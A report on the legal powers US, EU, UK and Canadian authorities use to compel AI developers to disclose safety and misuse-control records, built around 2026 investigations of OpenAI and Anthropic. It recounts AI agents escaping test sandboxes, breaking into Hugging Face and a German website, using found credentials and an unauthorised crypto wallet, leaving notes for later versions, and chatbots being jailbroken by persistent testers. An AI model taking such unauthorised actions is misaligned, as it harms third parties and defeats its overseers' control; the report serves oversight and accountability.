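**Answers and testimony.** Whoever produces the documents must swear that the company has handed over everything the demand requires. The company must also answer written questions under oath or give its reasons for objecting to them. Witnesses testify in private before an FTC investigator, and only their lawyer and a stenographer may also be present. CBS News therefore seems to have been mistaken in suggesting that executives might have to testify before Congress. The lawyer may interrupt only to object on the basis of a legal right or privilege, and the witness can review and correct the transcript.

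The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the latest step in its AI safety inquiry to become public. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors that day, and its prospectus warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. The FTC also plans to send demands to outside organisations, and METR is reportedly among the subjects of the inquiry.

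**Court enforcement and sanctions.** If a company ignores a CID, the FTC has to ask for an order from a federal district court where the company is based or does business. The FTC cannot punish the company on its own. For Anthropic and OpenAI, both headquartered in San Francisco, the court would probably be the Northern District of California. The company can argue its objections again there and appeal if it loses. Disobeying the court's final order is contempt, for which a judge can impose mounting fines or, for an individual, jail.

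In one complete example from materials compiled by Cole, Kraver and Nash (2025), the FTC rejected a petition from Leader Automotive, a group of car dealerships, and then asked a court to enforce its civil investigative demand (CID). In practice, a CID therefore binds only once a court enforces it, although the company is legally obliged to comply from the start. Lying or destroying records is far riskier than refusing. Destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, even if no court is involved.

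### What a court asks before it enforces a demand

Companies seldom let a dispute get that far, partly because they usually lose. Three Supreme Court decisions set the test. In *Oklahoma Press* (1946), federal officials enforcing the minimum-wage law had subpoenaed newspapers' records. The Court rejected the newspapers' argument that the officials first had to prove that the law applied to them. It was enough that Congress had authorised the investigation, the documents were relevant to it and the demand was not excessive.

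In *Morton Salt* (1950), the FTC had ordered salt producers to report on whether they were obeying an earlier ruling against them. The Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law. A demand is valid if it is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite and seeks reasonably relevant information.

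In *Powell* (1964), the tax authorities wanted to re-examine returns after the ordinary time limit had passed. The Court again did not require probable cause, the standard for a search warrant. The government had to show that it had a legitimate purpose, that the information was relevant to that purpose, that it did not already have the information, and that it had followed its own procedures. The Court added that a judge should not enforce a demand made for an improper purpose, such as to harass the recipient or pressure them in a separate dispute. The recipient has to prove the improper purpose.

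Suppose the FTC asks OpenAI for minutes of the meetings where its leaders approved a model's release. If OpenAI has told customers that it tests models carefully before release, the minutes are plainly relevant to whether that is true. Arguing that consumer law doesn't cover agent incidents would probably fail at this stage, for the same reason the newspapers' argument did. OpenAI would have a better chance objecting to the volume of documents requested, since judges are more willing to narrow a demand than to reject it.

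A challenge can take years even when it fails. On 19 April 2016 Maura Healey, then attorney general of Massachusetts, sent ExxonMobil a CID under the state's consumer-protection law. She wanted records, going back to the 1970s, of what the company knew about climate change, to compare with what it had told consumers and investors. In June Exxon asked a state court to set the demand aside and sued Healey in a federal court in Texas. The state judge ordered Exxon to comply in January 2017. The state's highest court upheld that order in April 2018, and in January 2019 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

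Exxon fought Massachusetts's demand for two years and nine months, and the state did not sue the company over its conduct until October 2019. Exxon resisted unusually hard, so most disputes should end much sooner. But a similar delay would badly weaken an inquiry into an AI developer, which may replace its models several times a year. The developer would have to preserve its records during the dispute, but the engineers who understood the system might leave before it produced them.

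### Other instruments

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it can compel | Where to object first | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC CID | A commissioner, under a resolution | Documents, objects, written answers, testimony | FTC | Federal court order, then contempt |
| FTC 6(b) order | A commissioner, under a resolution | Written reports and answers | FTC | Federal court order; daily penalties |
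| Alabama subpoena | Attorney general | Documents, testimony | Attorney general or state court | State court order |
| California subpoena | Attorney general or a delegate | Documents, written answers, testimony | Attorney general or state court | State court order, then contempt |
| New York subpoena | Attorney general | Documents, testimony | Attorney general, then state court | State court order |
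| Florida criminal subpoena | Prosecutor | Documents, testimony | State court | Contempt |
| Congressional subpoena | Committee, usually through its chair | Documents, testimony | The committee | Contempt vote, then prosecution or a lawsuit |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) subpoena | Staff named in a formal order | Documents, testimony | SEC staff | Federal court order, then contempt |

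The FTC uses 6(b) orders to conduct studies. A company that ignores one faces a penalty of only hundreds of dollars a day, starting 30 days after a formal notice of default. A federal paperwork law requires White House clearance before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more companies in a general study, which is probably why the FTC's two AI studies went to only five and seven. A 6(b) study could compare how several developers staff their review teams, which an investigation of one company would not show. But once the FTC suspects a particular company of an unfair or deceptive practice, it has to use a civil investigative demand (CID) instead.

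#### State attorneys general

Most states have a consumer law modelled on Section 5, and their attorneys general can issue demands without a commission's approval. Alabama issued its subpoena to OpenAI under section 8-19-9 of the state's code, part of the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. California grants a wider power in sections 11180 onwards of its Government Code. The head of any state department can investigate any matter within the department's jurisdiction, so the attorney general can use the same kind of subpoena to look into consumer protection, charities and other subjects. In 1961, California's Supreme Court adopted a test much like *Morton Salt*'s.

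In New York, the attorney general can subpoena records when investigating deceptive practices or repeated fraud and illegality. A law signed in December 2025 added unfair and abusive practices to these grounds, so the attorney general can investigate weak safeguards even if a company made no false claim about them. Anyone who wants to challenge a subpoena must ask the attorney general to withdraw or change it before going to court. Ignoring a subpoena carries a penalty of at most $50, plus any damages the refusal caused. The more serious sanction, contempt, applies only if the recipient disobeys a judge's order to comply.

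States can also issue subpoenas jointly. On 12 June New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. It covered advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and older users, company policies and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user (Lyn 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). OpenAI confirmed the subpoena the next day and promised to engage constructively (The Indian Express, *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*). A joint subpoena spares the company dozens of overlapping negotiations and lets small states share the work of reviewing what it produces. Each state keeps its own right to sue. Most of the listed subjects concern the design of ChatGPT, but sycophancy also bears on misuse, since a model inclined to agree may go along with a user who is planning violence.

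#### OpenAI as a charity

California has a power over OpenAI that it lacks over Anthropic. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a charity now called the OpenAI Foundation still controls the business. Under section 12588 of the Government Code, the attorney general can investigate whether a charity is serving its purposes and order people connected with it to produce records. The attorney general need not suspect that anyone deceived a consumer. The Foundation's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. An inquiry into whether it is serving that purpose could easily cover safety controls.

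The charity's status also gave California and Delaware leverage in 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public mission against profit. Their attorneys general could have opposed the plan, but that October they agreed not to in return for commitments. The charity's Safety and Security Committee kept the authority to oversee safety work and to halt a model's release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also promised Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

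These commitments give an investigator something much more definite to check than whether a safeguard was reasonable. California could ask, for example, whether anyone told the committee in June 2026 about the agents' message board and, if so, what the committee did. The committee's minutes would show the answer. A company that was never a charity has made no comparable promise to an attorney general, so the state would have to pursue the same question under consumer law.

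#### Florida's criminal inquiry and civil suit

Florida has used both criminal and civil powers against OpenAI. Its prosecutors can subpoena witnesses and records without the grand jury that federal prosecutors normally use, so the subpoenas in the attorney general's inquiry into the Florida State University shooting needed no outside approval. A recipient can object only to a judge. A company cannot withhold documents because they might incriminate it, but an employee can decline to give testimony that might incriminate themselves.

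A conviction looks unlikely based on public information. Florida treats someone who aids or counsels a crime as having committed it, but prosecutors must ordinarily show that the helper intended the crime to happen. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI had that intent. The inquiry could still uncover the records that matter most for misuse controls, because prosecutors would want to know whether the company's systems flagged the suspect and who saw any alert.

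In June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its civil suit, which also names Altman, alleges that they knowingly released an unsafe product and ignored warnings. On 28 September the state asked the court for a temporary injunction, citing an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential incidents. Now that Florida has sued, both sides can demand documents from each other under the court's rules, with a judge to settle disputes. The FTC would also have to gather evidence this way if it sued, because the law authorises civil investigative demands (CIDs) only before proceedings begin.

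#### Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission

A congressional committee can issue a subpoena without suspecting wrongdoing, as long as it has a legislative purpose, and proposals to regulate AI would provide one. Enforcement is the weak point. The full House or Senate can vote to hold a witness in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, but the department may decline to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena. Congress may use these powers more after the Democratic victories in the 2026 midterm elections. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has said that AI's risks to national security will be a priority from January 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests*.

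Congress can also learn about misuse controls without compelling anyone. At Hassan's request, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested the four chatbots in May 2026. Each at first refused to help plan a terrorist attack, but persistent testers got usable material from each in under 12 hours. The companies say they have since improved their safeguards. Congress could use a subpoena to find out what the test could not show, including whether the companies' systems flagged the testers' accounts and whether a reviewer looked at them.

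The SEC, which regulates the sale of shares, became more relevant to AI companies' misuse controls when Anthropic listed its shares in November. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June. Once a company sells shares to the public, a misleading claim about its safeguards may deceive investors as well as customers. Before SEC staff can compel evidence, the commissioners must approve a formal order of investigation. The commissioners took back this power from the enforcement director in March 2025. The staff named in the order can then issue subpoenas, which a federal court enforces.

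Going public can lead a company to disclose information before it receives any subpoena. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus included about 94 pages of risk factors. The prospectus disclosed that four models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One had found a stored password, taken administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic had also delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft. It disclosed all this without being asked because a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus can be liable to the people who bought its shares.

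## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada compel disclosure

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI models directly, unlike the laws that US investigators use, so the European Commission can demand a developer's safety records without suspecting that the company deceived or injured anyone. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and run inside other companies' products. Britain and Canada have no equivalent law, and their regulators rely on laws about online content and personal data.

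### Four steps under the AI Act

Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is in this group. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Commission guidance names four such risks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*: biological attacks, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model. The first three mainly concern misuse, and the last concerns agent incidents.

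The AI Office usually starts by talking to the company. It calls these compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It may use its formal powers when the dialogues aren't enough.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission may ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and anything else it needs to assess whether the company is complying. The AI Office's advisory panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request by giving substantiated reasons. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong answer. The company's lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains fully responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

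The articles on models give the Commission no power to summon witnesses or enter offices, so it cannot demand testimony from executives as the FTC can. But according to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system that a developer has built on its own model. ChatGPT appears to fit that description, so officials might be able to question OpenAI's staff about the chatbot's filters, though not about a test of the underlying model.

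The second step is an evaluation of the model. Under Article 92, the AI Office can conduct one if the information from Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then bring in independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

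In July 2026 the Commission set out the kinds of access it can request in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. It can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Evaluators with this access could perhaps run a model with its classifiers on and then off, and measure how much the classifiers stop.

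The third step is a request for measures under Article 93. The Commission can tell a company to comply with its documentation duties, and it can restrict the sale of a model, withdraw the model or recall it. It can also require new safeguards against a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission therefore cannot order better misuse controls just because an official finds weak ones when reading a company's documents. The company may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

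As a last step, the Commission can fine a company under Article 101 up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The same ceiling applies to breaking the Act's rules, refusing access to a model, ignoring a request for measures, and giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so a careless answer can be enough. It must also consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted when setting the amount, so the fine for a single wrong answer would probably be far below the maximum.

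Unlike the FTC, the Commission can fine an uncooperative company without going to court. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests within weeks of gaining these powers. A Commission spokesman had confirmed them by 26 August, when Borak reported them. The article on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which is probably where the later date comes from.

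The Commission may have questioned far fewer than 30 companies about misuse controls. Mondaq's article describes two sets of requests. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data received questions about copyright and transparency. An undisclosed number of developers, including some of the most advanced, received questions about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Only the second set covered anything like misuse controls.

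Reports also differ on when the later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agent incidents were sent. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said October. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent them the previous Friday, 6 November. Her account is better evidence because it is on the record and more specific, although the Commission may have approached the companies informally in October. The French technology site KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and replied on 24 November.

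The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. The Act already requires companies to report serious incidents. Virkkunen said they had filed reports, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

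Reuters reported that in July both companies had told the Commission about their best-known incidents before publishing them. OpenAI also reported that its agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that a report must be "quite precise and accurate" about planned measures, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. A request for information can make a company search its logs for incidents it had missed or thought too minor to report. The AI Office also has a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, and an engineer could use it to tell the office which logs to ask for.

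When Bloomberg reported the plan for formal proceedings on 4 December, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would begin the formal route to a fine. It would not give the Commission new ways to collect evidence, because the July regulation lets it use all its investigative powers beforehand. In an emergency, the Commission can act sooner by temporarily keeping a model off the market if it finds a likely infringement and a risk of serious damage.

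The timing of the Hugging Face intrusion complicates any fine. Developers have had to manage systemic risks since August 2025, but the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about three weeks before the Commission's power to fine developers under Article 101 took effect. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot impose a penalty that was unavailable at the time. The Commission could reply that the weaknesses lasted into August, if its evidence shows that. The companies gave their answers in November, after Article 101 took effect, so a misleading answer might be easier to punish than the intrusion.

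### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The most serious legal dispute is whether the Act applied to these incidents at all. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Punto Informatico reported that some lawyers conclude that models still in testing fall outside the Act. Four members of the European Parliament read it the same way, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They cited the gap as a reason to revive plans for an AI liability law, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

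A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the AI Office will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Regnier has said more broadly that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control in a way that affects the market.

The agents' escape alone looks like a weak argument for applying the Act. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers has not been supplied to anyone. The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and OpenAI believed its agents were in a sandbox.

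The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A developer with a model already on sale in the EU has this duty at all times, and a test that goes badly wrong may be evidence that it neglected the duty. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly supports this argument. It explains that purely internal use of a model can be exempt from the rules, but not if the model has systemic risk. However, that passage concerns models built into a system that someone offers or puts into use, so it doesn't settle whether the rules cover a model that has never left the laboratory.

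The exemption for work before release may therefore cover one of the two models that OpenAI was testing but not the other. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU by 8 July, the exemption should not cover it. It is much more likely to cover the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. The Commission might not need to prove otherwise, because OpenAI tested both models in the same operation. Records of the sandbox, the monitoring and the decision to let the run continue are relevant to Sol's risk assessment even if the research model is exempt.

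The dispute matters mainly for misuse by insiders, since customers can only misuse a model that the company has released to them. An employee could use a powerful unreleased model for months, and if the exemption covers that model, the AI Office might have no right to ask who had access.

### The right to evaluate a model and access in practice

The Commission's attempt to examine Anthropic's Mythos shows how long access can take. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave it only to selected partners. On 11 May Regnier said that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without reaching that stage, according to Reuters. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Regnier did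 not directly answer a journalist who asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos. Only the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had examined Mythos directly.

In May, the Commission had no power to demand access to Mythos. Regnier promised that once its powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to the model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA was testing Mythos by mid-September, five months after Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release.

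The Next Web presented the agreement as an early example of the AI Act at work and credited Article 55. But Article 55 only puts duties on developers, and the power to demand access is in Article 92. The Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement, and the access Anthropic had accepted in June was probably voluntary. Nobody has yet shown how quickly a compulsory request would work.

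Anthropic's reluctance may not explain the whole delay. The New Indian Express reported that it took the EU months to test Mythos "following US export control orders", and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. A European fine is of little use if US law forbids the company to hand over the model. Article 101 also requires negligence or intent for a fine, and the company could argue that it had been neither negligent nor deliberately obstructive.

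Even with access, the AI Office needs people who can use it. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July, and 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Evaluators also need to know which version they are testing. Anthropic has released a restricted Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards, and neither the company nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA is testing. Results from one configuration may be of little use in judging the controls on another.

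Evaluators can also cause the kind of incident they are investigating. The UK institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten runs, according to Euronext's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*. Some agents continued potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. The July regulation lets the Commission make a developer disable logging that could record the work of the Commission's evaluators. This prevents the developer from watching the test and adapting to it, but may also remove a chance to notice an agent escaping.

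### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with the strictest rules for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lets the Commission demand documents, inspect premises and require explanations of algorithms. In January 2026, the Commission applied the Act to a chatbot, Grok, which people had used to make sexual images. It ordered the social network X to keep its internal documents about Grok, and later that month opened proceedings on whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform. The Act applied because Grok was built into X, which the law already covered.

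ChatGPT is harder to classify. Its search function had more than 120 million monthly users in the EU by late 2025, according to Infostart's *Mi legyen az MI sorsa?* (2025), citing Politico. Officials then expected to decide around mid-2026 how to apply the law to ChatGPT. If the Commission classifies only the search function, OpenAI would have to report on the risks of its search results but could leave out much of how ChatGPT answers other questions, including its refusals.

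### The UK and Canada

Britain's AI Security Institute receives models under voluntary agreements, but two regulators can compel companies to answer. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, sends information notices and can make a company name a senior manager who is responsible for the reply and may be prosecuted over it. It can also require a skilled-person report, in which an expert whom Ofcom appoints or approves examines the company at the company's expense. Such a report would suit misuse controls well because the expert could test a sample of flagged accounts as well as read the policy.

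In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran an AI site for making fake nude images, £50,000 for lacking age checks and another £5,000 for ignoring an information request. Ofcom's powers over general chatbots are narrower. Under the guidance in force at the start of 2026, a chatbot was outside the Online Safety Act if it did not search the web, produce pornography or let users share content with one another. The government promised in February to extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

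The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can also send information notices. Its assessment notices go further and let staff enter premises, examine systems and watch how a company handles personal data. The office's case against Snap, the owner of Snapchat, concerned one internal document, the privacy risk assessment for its chatbot, My AI. In October 2023 the office issued a provisional notice that Snap might not have properly assessed the risks before launch. The inquiry led Snap to carry out a fuller assessment, and the office closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. The new assessment could not show how carefully Snap had considered the risks before it released the chatbot.

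Canada's federal privacy commissioner can summon witnesses, take evidence under oath, demand records and enter business premises. But the commissioner cannot fine a company for breaking the privacy law or order it to change, and must ask the Federal Court for a binding order. This limit mattered in the case of Clearview AI, a US firm that built a facial recognition tool from billions of online photographs. In February 2021 the federal commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly found that Clearview had broken Canadian law. Clearview rejected their recommendations, and that December the three provincial offices used their own powers to order it to stop collecting Canadians' images and delete those it had. The same four offices began investigating OpenAI in 2023 over its handling of personal data. Their powers are less suited to the central issue in British Columbia's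 lawsuit, since a decision not to call the police is not obviously a breach of privacy.

| Authority and law | What it can compel | Maximum penalty for a missing or false answer |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act (models) | Documents, written answers, access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| European Commission, Digital Services Act | Documents, answers, inspections, explanations of algorithms | 1% of worldwide turnover |
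| Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Documents, answers, interviews, skilled-person reports | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher; prosecution |
| Information Commissioner's Office, data protection law | Documents, answers, on-site assessments | 4% of worldwide turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher; prosecution for false statements |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada, federal privacy law | Documents, sworn testimony, entry to premises | C$100,000 on conviction for obstruction |

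## What two subpoenas asked for and what came back

A company has to hand over only what an official's demand covers, so the wording of the demand matters as much as the legal power behind it. Alabama and California both subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Alabama published its whole subpoena, but there appears to be no public record of what OpenAI sent back. California announced only the subject of its subpoena, but later described OpenAI's reply in a lawsuit.

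### How Alabama defined its terms

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced on 24 August 2026 that the state was investigating whether OpenAI broke state consumer protection laws by failing to ensure that its products were safe, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). His office had issued a subpoena four days earlier, the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). Its title describes an order to produce documents, but it also requires written answers, so it works much like the FTC's civil investigative demands.

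Much of the subpoena's reach comes from its definitions. "OpenAI" means six named companies, including the charity that controls the business, and their employees, officers and board members, so the demand covers board papers. Each differing version of a document counts as a separate document, even if the only difference is a note in the margin. A document "relates to" a subject if it is relevant to that subject in any way.

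The definition of the "July 2026 Intrusion" starts with the incident as described in OpenAI's first blog post, as it stood on 6 August, and Hugging Face's technical timeline, as it stood on 19 August. Because the dates are fixed, OpenAI cannot narrow the subject by editing its post. The Next Web read the fixed dates as a sign of how the drafters view OpenAI, though they may just be ordinary caution about pages that companies often revise. The definition also covers any other unauthorised access by an OpenAI model during July, which was a sensible addition because in September OpenAI was still discovering incidents from the early summer.

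In its seventh request, Alabama asked for all materials relating to the unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing. The state did not define "materials", and it took its definition of a document from the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which a recording can consist of numbers stored in any form. Read literally, the request could cover the model's weights. Alabama surely didn't want those, and would have had to protect them from theft if OpenAI had sent them. The two sides have to negotiate a workable scope for a request like this.

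### The sixteen requests

| Subject | Requests | What Alabama asked for |
|---|---|---|
| The July intrusion | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 10 | Staff involved, systems affected, how OpenAI found out, the unreleased model, the harm done |
| Other incidents | 11, 12, 13, 15 | Other break-ins, other uses of credentials found online, notes that models left for later versions of themselves |
| Other hacking tests | 16 | Every test that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation, including any use of ExploitGym |
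| Safety measures | 5, 6 | A detailed description of the measures in place for the July test, and all documents about them |
| Policies and their absence | 14 | Rules and oversight for safe testing, and any concerns that these were lacking |
| Staff who raised concerns | 8, 9 | The names of everyone who complained about the safety of any model test, and the documents about each complaint |

Alabama also asked for material about "concerns about the lack of" such policies, which is probably the most useful request for judging how OpenAI governs itself. A company can answer a request for its policies by sending only the final versions, but this request would also cover an engineer's email complaining that nobody checked who could run a model without its filters. The Next Web pointed out that evidence of something missing is much harder to produce than evidence of something that exists.

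The request for names has no time limit and covers any model test, not only the one in July. An official with the list could interview people who saw problems early and compare their warnings with what managers did next. The list might also discourage other employees from complaining. In their August letter, the 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to ensure that no one suffered for protected whistleblowing.

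In the same letter, the Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories criticised OpenAI for running the test without its usual classifiers. None of Alabama's sixteen requests mentions classifiers. One request asks for a description of the safety measures OpenAI "implemented", and OpenAI could reasonably reply that classifiers it had switched off were not among them. Documents about the decision to switch them off would still fall under the request for all documents about the test. But the name of whoever approved it, which is the fact most relevant to misuse controls, would arrive unlabelled in what is likely to be the largest set of documents.

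This gap probably exists because Alabama could ask precise questions only about what was already public. Six of its requests repeat wording from the 15-state letter almost exactly, according to The Next Web, and others quote OpenAI's blog post or a Reuters report. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, six days after Alabama issued the subpoena, so no request mentions the 27 June alert or the credentials that the sandboxes shared.

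### The log, the duty to preserve and the oath

If OpenAI withholds a document as privileged, it must list the document in a privilege log with its number, type, date, subject, author and recipients, the privilege claimed and the grounds for the claim. OpenAI must also send any part of the document that it can release without giving up the privilege. The log lets the state challenge a claim without reading the document. For example, if an entry shows that an engineer wrote to five others about a monitoring alert and copied in a lawyer, the state has good reason to ask whether the message sought legal advice.

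Alabama also wanted metadata, the details a computer stores about each file, including who held it and when it was created and last changed. If a file containing a containment procedure dates from 25 July, it is poor evidence of what staff were following in June. OpenAI must also supply any keys and instructions the state needs to use databases built on the company's own software, which would matter if OpenAI produced classifier logs.

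OpenAI must preserve any document that may be relevant and notify the state immediately if one is lost. To comply, the company would have to find and suspend its automatic deletion settings. This is more work for an AI developer than for most businesses, because the evidence includes logs from temporary computers that engineers may routinely wipe after a test.

OpenAI also has a continuing duty to add anything it obtains after its first reply. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 26 June a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment, and that OpenAI found out only in September. Alabama's request about other unauthorised access to accounts seems to cover the wallet, so OpenAI would have to report the incident even if it discovered it after answering.

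Finally, the person who supervised the reply must swear in a signed affidavit that the search was diligent and complete, that the answers are not misleading, and that the company withheld nothing except privileged material. They must also list everyone who prepared the reply and everyone who could testify that it is complete. This gives the state a named person to question if a document later turns up that OpenAI should have produced.

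The form's statement that nobody concealed or altered documents covers only OpenAI OpCo, the operating company, although the subpoena defines OpenAI as six companies. The form also requires the supervisor to swear that OpenAI withheld no relevant document. If Alabama agreed to accept a sample of the logs, the supervisor could not truthfully swear to that unless the two sides changed the wording. The line for the notary's date still reads 2025, which suggests that the state adapted a standard form.

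Alabama set a deadline of 10 a.m. on 14 September, 25 days after it issued the subpoena. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI met it. In August the company said it would share its technical report with the relevant authorities after an internal review, and it published the report well before the deadline. Alabama may have accepted the report as a first instalment or extended the time, as officials often do. OpenAI could also have contested the scope, since no request mentions Alabama or its consumers. The lack of news is weak evidence either way, because neither side has to announce a reply or a private extension.

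### Documents, explanations and figures

Alabama asked OpenAI for all documents or all materials on a subject in eleven of its sixteen requests. In three others it asked OpenAI to identify people or systems, and in only one did it ask for an explanation of the safety measures in the July test. The remaining request was for documents "sufficient to ascertain" the harm done, which lets OpenAI choose a few that establish the facts. Alabama did not ask OpenAI to measure how well any safeguard works.

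The FTC's July 2023 civil investigative demand relied much more on written answers. The FTC told OpenAI to describe in detail how it reduced the risk that its models would make false or disparaging statements about real people, according to the Washington Post, which obtained a leaked copy. The agency also asked how OpenAI assessed a product's safety before release, and for a list of the times it had held a model back because of the risks. The request for a list is a very good one, because a company with an impressive release procedure and an empty list would have to explain why it had never held back a model.

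In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. It asked how the companies measure, test and monitor for harmful effects before and after release, and how they enforce their own rules, such as age limits. A company would have to explain its methods to answer, so old emails alone would not be enough.

These differences partly reflect different aims. Alabama was investigating a particular event, so it needed to see what people wrote at the time, before anyone knew it would matter. The FTC's 2025 orders were for a study of an industry. But the form of a question also determines what kind of answer is possible, as the alert of 27 June illustrates.

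A request for all documents about that alert would bring in the alert itself, the responders' messages and perhaps a ticket recording that the run could continue. These would show who knew what, and when, but they might not explain why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue, because people often decide such things on calls that nobody writes up. The documents might also arrive among thousands of routine messages from the same week, and a badly chosen search term could leave out the most important message.

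A request for a written explanation would bring in a page or two that is much easier to understand than the documents, and a false statement in it would expose the company to penalties. But lawyers would draft it, probably already knowing how the incident ended. An explanation is most useful when investigators also have some of the documents and can look for discrepancies.

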